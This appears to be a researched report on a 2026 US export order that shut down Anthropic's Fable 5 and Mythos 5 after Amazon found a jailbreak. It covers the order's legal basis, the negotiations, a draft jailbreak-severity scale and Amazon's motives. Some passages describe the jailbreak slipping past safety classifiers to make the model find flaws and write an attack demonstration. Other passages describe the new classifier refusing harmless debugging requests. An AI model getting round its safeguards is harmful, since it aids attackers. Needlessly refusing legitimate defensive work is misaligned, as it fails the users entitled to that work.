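| The danger | The jailbreak gave access to a cyberweapon | The jailbreak was narrow and added nothing that other models could not do | Amazon's report and the government's assessment of it |

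Some of these claims are compatible. Anthropic's source denied that the government had previously communicated a national security threat, but the two sides could still have had other conversations that morning. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Anthropic could probably guess what the 1 p.m. call was about. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model while offering to keep talking. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

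What officials meant by fixing the jailbreak matters most. As thezvi points out, Anthropic could probably have blocked one particular technique within days, but no developer could promise that nobody would ever find another. Amodei was being stubborn about a modest request if officials wanted only that technique blocked, but if they wanted a guarantee against any others, Anthropic could satisfy them only by withdrawing the model.

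The government and Anthropic may also have been arguing about different dangers. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If that suspicion was the reason for the urgency, Amodei's argument that the jailbreak was minor would not have addressed the government's concern.

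In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. But people briefed on the talks had told The New York Times that the Commerce Department's review of Fable 5 found no significant concerns. A dated CAISI assessment would show whether government experts studied the jailbreak in the day or so between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. Kessler also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said this kind of letter didn't require their review.

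Reports differ on the NSA's role. The Times' sources said NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision, while The Washington Post reported that the agency had pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Both accounts could be true, since they describe different times. If both are, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to do something they were already considering.

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The same day, Hegseth posted that events had proved him right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever", which made the denial harder to believe. But some White House and intelligence officials were advancing a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA at the time, which is evidence against a single plan to punish the company. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. Internal emails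 would be the best evidence of motive, but in the Pentagon case such emails came out only because Anthropic sued.

### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

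According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

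The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for an order that covered British and Canadian users. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no earlier case where such a worry justified a worldwide licence requirement.

The order also depended on treating the model itself as controlled "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The Biden administration had tried to control model weights with a rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

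The biggest legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights and source code stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Under a 2016 rule, "theoretical or potential access" to technology was likewise not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

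Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access can amount to a release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover sharing that version with a foreigner. And the danger Sacks described in June was that Fable 5 might help people carry out cyberattacks, not that someone might distill it.

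Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a hacking tool. This would fit the government's worry better than a theory based on distillation, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, including their harmless answers. To defend such a broad restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

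The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who were the main reason for the global shutdown. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune after seeing the letter's contents that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

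Bullock also raised the First Amendment. In the 1990s the digital-rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that code is speech. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. The comparison is imperfect because the encryption cases protected people who wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic keeps Fable 5's code and weights secret and sells access. Customers might have a stronger claim, that the government was stopping them from receiving information. The government could reply that it was restricting a hacking capability, regardless of the opinions the model expressed.

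The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available to the public, which Harvard Law Review describes as a "plausible out" for Anthropic. But claiming that it had already published the model would have been hard to reconcile with the company's best argument, that its customers never receive the model.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have defined the dangerous capabilities and published a control on them in a temporary category kept for new technologies. This would have been more orderly, because all developers would have known what was restricted. Officials who thought the danger was immediate might have found it too slow, and the government was treating its own threshold for dangerous cyber capability as classified.

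### Whether a court could have reviewed the order

A judge might never have heard many of these arguments. Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions and waives the government's immunity from suit, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from that law.

The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). The federal government had moved computer files for 3D-printed guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, and 22 states and the District of Columbia sued. A trial judge blocked part of the change. On appeal, two of the three judges held that Congress had barred this kind of review and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. The third objected that the new system would escape proper oversight.

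This precedent was a particular problem for Anthropic because its home court in San Francisco must follow the Ninth Circuit. Even Judge Lin, who ruled that the Pentagon's designation was arbitrary, would probably have had to reject a claim that an export order was arbitrary, however weak the government's evidence. Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, and both are harder to prove than that a decision was badly reasoned.

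Moloney (2025) had already criticised Commerce's listings of foreign companies for often lacking transparency and getting only limited judicial review. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) drew a further warning from the Pentagon dispute, in which the supply-chain-risk designation was still in force in June although some lawyers had predicted in March that it would collapse as soon as it reached a court.

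### A customer sues

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Harvard Law Review gives the docket number as 1:26-cv-02225. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadians working in Canada. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI advances so quickly that it could not regain ground lost during a suspension.

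Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statutes and that Fable 5's answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. The second argument was unlikely to succeed because Lutnick had relied on a different statute.

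Legion dropped the case after its access returned, so no judge decided the issues it raised. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed the withdrawal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic is not known to have explained why it did not sue, so its reasons have to be inferred from its position in June. The most obvious is speed. In March Anthropic had waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction, which was fast for a court. Commerce partly reversed the June restrictions after about two and a half weeks. Anthropic could not have known it would, but it had grounds for optimism, because Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale "as soon as possible". A lawsuit would have made a quick return harder and would probably have failed.

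Anthropic also had more to lose than Legion did. Officials were preparing the NSA contract, the D.C. Circuit was still considering the Pentagon designation, and the company had confidentially filed to go public. Losing a lawsuit would have confirmed that Commerce could shut down any hosted model, including Anthropic's future ones. Legion's case put some pressure on the government without Anthropic having to attack the officials it was negotiating with.

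The immediate financial loss may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Axios noted that Fable 5 was expensive to run and that Anthropic was including it in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. The greater danger was that customers would stop trusting the models to stay available, and a quick settlement would reassure them sooner than a long court case.

This approach left the government's claim untested, which helps the government in its next dispute with a developer. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. A person familiar with the episode had made a similar point to Axios in June, calling the letter "a de-facto licensing regime". A developer considering whether to refuse a voluntary review now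 has to take into account a power that no court has ruled on.

### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

The Financial Times found that Anthropic and Amodei used terms related to risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words in 2026, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Digital Today. The newspaper analysed official statements, social media posts and contributed articles by both companies and their chief executives.

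The gap is large, but the count is a rough measure because companies use words about safety to reassure customers as well as to alarm them. Anthropic also spent much of the year disputing its label as a "supply-chain risk", and that phrase may have raised Anthropic's score.

Sacks used Anthropic's warnings against it, writing that the company had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked for regulation, so it had no right to call a jailbreak minor. EFF, which opposed the order, also thought Anthropic had added to public anxiety by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. Five days before the launch, Anthropic had published a call for an option to slow AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

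The timing does not support the idea that these warnings caused the order. Anthropic had been describing Mythos as dangerous since April, yet it says the government raised no objection when told of the June launch. Officials acted the day after Amazon reported a jailbreak. The NSA was also using Mythos, and government testers had examined Fable 5, so officials would probably have known about the model's hacking skills even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

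OpenAI's experience also counts against the claim. OpenAI had a much lower score, yet the White House still asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. That was a request, however, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. Anthropic's rhetoric may have contributed to the harsher treatment, as may its fight with the Pentagon or Amodei's refusal on the phone, but comparing two companies cannot separate these causes.

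It is also unfair to treat support for regulation as consent to every form of it. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, replied to such comments by saying that officials had chosen "a very wrong point" among many possible kinds of regulation. Thierer understood the temptation to tell Anthropic that it had brought the order on itself, but called the order "truly outrageous" on its merits.

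The warnings probably did more to weaken Anthropic's defence than to provoke the order. After months of describing Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, the company had a few hours to convince officials that a flaw in its safeguards was not unusual. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less about their models' dangers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make laboratories less open with the government, so officials would know less about the models they most want to control.

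## How the June order was lifted: eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, two days after the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Company officials had also met the administration by video every day, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reported that Amodei spent the weekend calling officials but could not persuade them to reverse the order. The order stayed in place until 30 June. Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from unnamed sources and two letters by Lutnick that reporters saw.

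### The first week of talks

The two sides met in person on Monday 15 June. In AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026), a person close to the talks said the two sides were not yet discussing how to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the meetings had ended in an impasse.

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer can promise that, so if officials did demand it, they eventually settled for less.

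Anthropic gained some foreign support that week at the G7 summit in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron wanted European access to the best American models and discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that the leaders had considered giving access to selected "trusted partners", which Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes as a possible way around the restrictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* notes that the meeting produced no binding commitments.

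It may have mattered more that Trump and Amodei were in the same room. In an interview published on 19 June, Axios (2026) asked Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a national security threat. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," he answered. He had found Amodei "nice" and "smart", and thought Amodei had responded responsibly. Trump still declined to rule out using the Defense Production Act against the company.

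By then the negotiators were also making progress. Herrera and Nolan cite an 18 June Politico report that the negotiators were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. GMT8 Press (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic had sent Lutnick a proposal promising closer cooperation and faster handling of security risks.

Some members of Congress also raised questions about the order. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), addressed to Lutnick on 18 June, calls the order a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the wider AI industry. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" motivated the order.

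### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them make it identify security flaws in software and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied on 12 June that other models could do the same, but named only OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fuller comparison. Three less capable models found the same flaws: GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the single attack demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests, and it badly wanted this result. But Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the comparison, and officials are not known to have published a test that contradicts it.

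However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Weaker models would be expected to do well on such code. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which can find flaws that other models miss, so officials could reasonably ask whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets.

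Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak got only requests in this margin past the classifiers. Outsiders cannot confirm that without testing the jailbreak on difficult code.

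Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, wrote the firm's post. She helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software.

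Anthropic's choice of reviewer annoyed some officials. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". That view of her has no bearing on whether her review was correct, but it suggests that a developer who wants to convince officials should pick an expert they already trust, or let them choose one.

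Other security professionals objected in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening, and Kahn counted about 100 a day later, from companies including Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took a useful tool from defenders while attackers kept theirs. Defense One (2026) adds that they asked for public rule-making and for "appropriate time given to remediate".

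Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore weak evidence about this particular jailbreak, though it is good evidence of how practitioners weigh defence against attack.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Sacks said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Lutnick's order cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's comparison is a good answer to that risk as far as Amazon's findings are concerned, since a Chinese agency could get the same results from a Chinese model, but it does not address the separate suspicion that a group linked to China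 already had access.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews that month, so only the company's paraphrase is available. If it is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. But they could still have regarded Amazon's technique as a gap worth closing, and Anthropic does not say whether they had reached their favourable view of the safeguards before 12 June.

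The jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence. The government could still have been right to worry if it had tested the technique on harder code or knew of a real attack, but it has not shown either.

### Mythos 5 returns first

Lutnick partly lifted the order on Friday 26 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. He had sent the original order to Amodei. More than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, could now use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed the institutions. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so Anthropic's foreign researchers could work on Mythos 5 again.

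Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He did not explain how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and the alarm had been about safeguards failing. The sequence makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet a hundred named institutions but not the general public.

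A day later, most agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios's *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. S&P Global reported that no interagency review had preceded the order. If Axios's source was right, Commerce could close the model to foreigners by itself in a day but needed several other agencies' consent to reopen it. A company then has to satisfy the most reluctant agency, which may not be the one that acted against it. Axios credits Lutnick and Bessent with helping to calm the dispute.

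### The terms of 30 June

On 30 June, Lutnick announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Reuters saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments Lutnick gave as his reasons for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

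These terms set no threshold for a security risk and no deadline for addressing one, and the Commerce Department apparently decides whether Anthropic has kept them. They also reach further than the order, which restricted two models, because they extend to models Anthropic has not yet built.

The most concrete concession was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker much. But the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes these to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

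Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expected other American developers to make their models refuse more requests, to avoid being put under export controls themselves. Her claim that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour is compatible with the 99% figure, because she meant that any fix would also block useful work, and Anthropic concedes that its fix does.

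Anthropic also published a longer list of promises, which it acknowledged mixed existing work with new proposals. Much of the list builds on work Anthropic was already doing or on proposals already in the June executive order.

| Subject | Before the order of 12 June | Promised on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Nearly two years of government testing | "Expanded" early access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers |
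| Jailbreaks and misuse | Anthropic published reports on threats it had found | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication |
| Software flaws | Trump's order of 2 June had set up a voluntary clearinghouse | Anthropic will take part |
| Research | Some joint work on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power |

Even the access to safeguards had a precedent. Government testers had previously seen the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave to their attempts, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The staff and the computing power look like the largest additions, because they cost money and officials had accused Anthropic in April of lacking computing power. Anthropic did not say how much it would provide.

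The government gave up only the restriction it had imposed eighteen days earlier. The settlement also did not solve the problem that had turned a rule about foreigners into a global shutdown. Axios had asked whether Fable 5 would return with identity checks, but Anthropic announced none, so a similar order would probably force the company to cut off all users again.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

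When Amodei and the officials argued on 12 June about how serious the jailbreak was, they had no agreed way to measure it. Researchers who report jailbreaks have the same problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that developers listen to such reports but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to fix the flaws. Gleave, one of its authors, writes from experience as head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release.

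Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria, and the total puts it in one of five bands from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

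The table applies the criteria to Amazon's report. The last column is an illustration based on public accounts, not a rating by Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | An attacker can do things that existing tools and other models do not allow | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low to medium: several flaws, but only one attack demonstration |
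| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Low to medium: Moussouris describes several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique | High: Amazon found it within days of the launch, and the press then reported it |

Under the draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so the June jailbreak would be CJS-0 and the other three rows would not count. If officials showed that the technique also exposed flaws no other available model could find, the capability score would rise above zero and the other three rows would count. An easily learned technique could then receive a fairly high rating. The whole dispute would therefore depend on whether the technique exposes such flaws, which both sides could test.

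Assessors may also raise a rating above the calculated level, but never lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that nobody can fix the problem soon. An official could quote Moussouris to support that reason, although she was arguing for leaving the model alone.

The scale's baseline moves as capabilities become common. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, as IT Brief New Zealand also explains. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds. But it means that a capability stops counting as dangerous once enough companies sell it, which a government worried about the total level of risk might not accept. The company with the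 most capable model, which in June was Anthropic, also gets the highest scores.

An agreed scale would still have helped Anthropic on 12 June. Amodei could have pointed to a low rating that the government had accepted in advance, and officials would have had to dispute the score or explain why they were acting anyway. If the scale also set a response time for each band, a company with a moderate finding could ask for days instead of 90 minutes. Members of Congress and judges could compare the government's decision with the scale. A company would lose some freedom, because it could hardly call a jailbreak minor if its own scale rated it critical.

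The scale's leverage depends on who assigns the scores, and the draft does not settle who decides when a developer and the government disagree. Anthropic is writing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and has invited other companies to join. Officials have given feedback. Politico had reported in mid-June that the framework would be a joint one, but Anthropic did not list officials among the drafters. Several of these companies sell models that the scale would rate, so they have an interest in lenient scores. Amazon's position is more mixed, since it reported the June jailbreak and is also a large investor in Anthropic. The government has not publicly promised to follow the scale, and until it does, companies can cite a low rating only as an argument.

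### Safety fix, settlement or informal licence

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic fixed the problem and the government then allowed the models back. The new classifier supports this, as does the work several agencies apparently did before approving Fable 5. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the fix cannot have reduced the danger much. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's own test. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop them, attackers could get similar help from it or from a rival's model. If the comparison is wrong, the classifier reduced the danger more, and Anthropic was wrong to call the jailbreak minor.

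The talks also seem to have produced a settlement that let both sides avoid admitting a mistake. Trump had stopped calling Anthropic a threat by 19 June, a week before any model came back. Lutnick could announce commitments, many of which extended existing practice, and Anthropic could keep saying that the jailbreak was minor. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes an "uneasy truce" that mostly restored the previous situation, and notes that Anthropic's planned share sale gave it another reason to settle. Spencer Fane's title, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, expresses a similar view.

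Others saw the beginning of a licensing system. Semafor wrote that Lutnick's first letter marked a "new regulatory regime", Axios called the regime "ad hoc", and Mayer Brown described the company-specific controls as unprecedented. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required the company to get approval before selling the model to Americans. Mythos 5 is stronger evidence, because Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to more partners at home and abroad, even though from 30 June it needed no licence to give the model to anyone.

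The June arrangement lacked the published criteria and application process of a real licensing system, and the appeal process that most have. Other developers were therefore under no new legal duty, but they also could not know what would satisfy the government. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, complained that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view". Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the process as fast, telling Semafor it had taken "just two weeks".

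The settlement explanation best fits the timing of the talks, but informal licensing better describes the relationship that followed. When Axios asked Lutnick in early September whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "We trust Anthropic," and explained, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

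## Amazon, other partners and Anthropic's planned share sale

Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, gave the warning that prompted the June order. The order came eleven days after Anthropic took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, so any dispute with the government could affect what investors would pay for them.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon deals with Anthropic in at least six ways, and an order against Anthropic affects each of them differently.

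| Amazon's role | Scale | Effect of an order against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | About $18 billion invested | Amazon loses if Anthropic's value falls |
| Cloud host | At least $110 billion promised over ten years | Anthropic owes the money even if it uses less computing power |
| Seller of Claude | Keeps a fee on sales through its cloud | Amazon loses fees while a model is offline |
| Customer | Launch partner in Project Glasswing | Amazon may lose a tool for finding its own security flaws |
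| Competitor | Sells its own Nova models | Amazon may win some of Claude's customers |
| Government contractor | Sells cloud services to public agencies | Amazon needs officials to trust it |

By June, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives $18 billion, citing one of Amazon's quarterly reports. The June figure was a minimum, so the difference doesn't prove that Amazon added $5 billion after the dispute.

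Amazon invested much of this money through notes, which are loans it can turn into shares. The notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon's 14.6% of the company was worth about $161 billion at that price. Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes. But it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the share sale, so the rest remain loans for now.

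Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It owes both sums "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. These companies can also see some of Anthropic's prices and terms.

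Amazon's investment gives it no formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". All of Amazon's shares are in this class. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust chooses most of the directors. Amazon therefore can't order Amodei to settle with the Pentagon or withdraw a model. It has influence because Anthropic needs its computers and customers, and because Amazon has access to senior officials.

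### How the finding reached Washington

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch, and the company promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then raised the finding with the government on Thursday 11 June.

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy already had a call scheduled that day with White House officials about something else. When he mentioned the jailbreak, they encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies'.

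Sources told Axios, however, that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, which suggests that the company approached them deliberately. Both accounts could be accurate if Jassy raised the subject on the scheduled call and Amazon followed up with the report that evening.

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them or report what they said, so their calls are hard to interpret. If they had found similar weaknesses themselves, Anthropic would have had more trouble dismissing the jailbreak as minor. If they had only heard about Amazon's finding, their calls would have added urgency but no new evidence. Some may also have been Anthropic's competitors, with an interest in seeing Fable 5 withdrawn.

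Amazon's warning probably carried more weight because Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Nolan recounts that when Sacks defended the order, he stressed that the jailbreak had come from a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. Officials could have dismissed a complaint from OpenAI as an attack on a rival, but they had less reason to doubt a company that would lose money if they acted on its warning.

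### Why Amazon raised it

Amazon has said little about its reasons. Its spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share details of those discussions.

Amazon may simply have felt a duty to report a danger. It told Anthropic as well as the government, and Jassy's comments about other developers' models suggest that he was worried about hacking in general. Amazon also had a practical reason for concern, since it runs computers for many businesses and public bodies that attackers might target. But researchers who find a security flaw normally give the developer time to repair it before involving others, and Anthropic had at most two days. The flaws that the researchers got Fable 5 to find were already public or planted, according to Luta Security, so the finding did not obviously require a call to the Treasury secretary.

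A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that officials had asked the company for feedback on the new model. It is unclear whether Amazon had already begun its tests by then. The spokesperson's remark about governments seeking advice is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. The same is true of The Washington Post's report that the NSA wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out, since officials who were already worried would have had a reason to consult a large cloud company. However, the account is convenient for Amazon because it makes the company look less like an informer.

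Herrera and Nolan favour the explanation that the crackdown "happened almost by accident". The scheduled call explains why the warning reached the White House that day, but Jassy still chose to mention the jailbreak and then repeat it to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, though they don't know whether he expected export controls.

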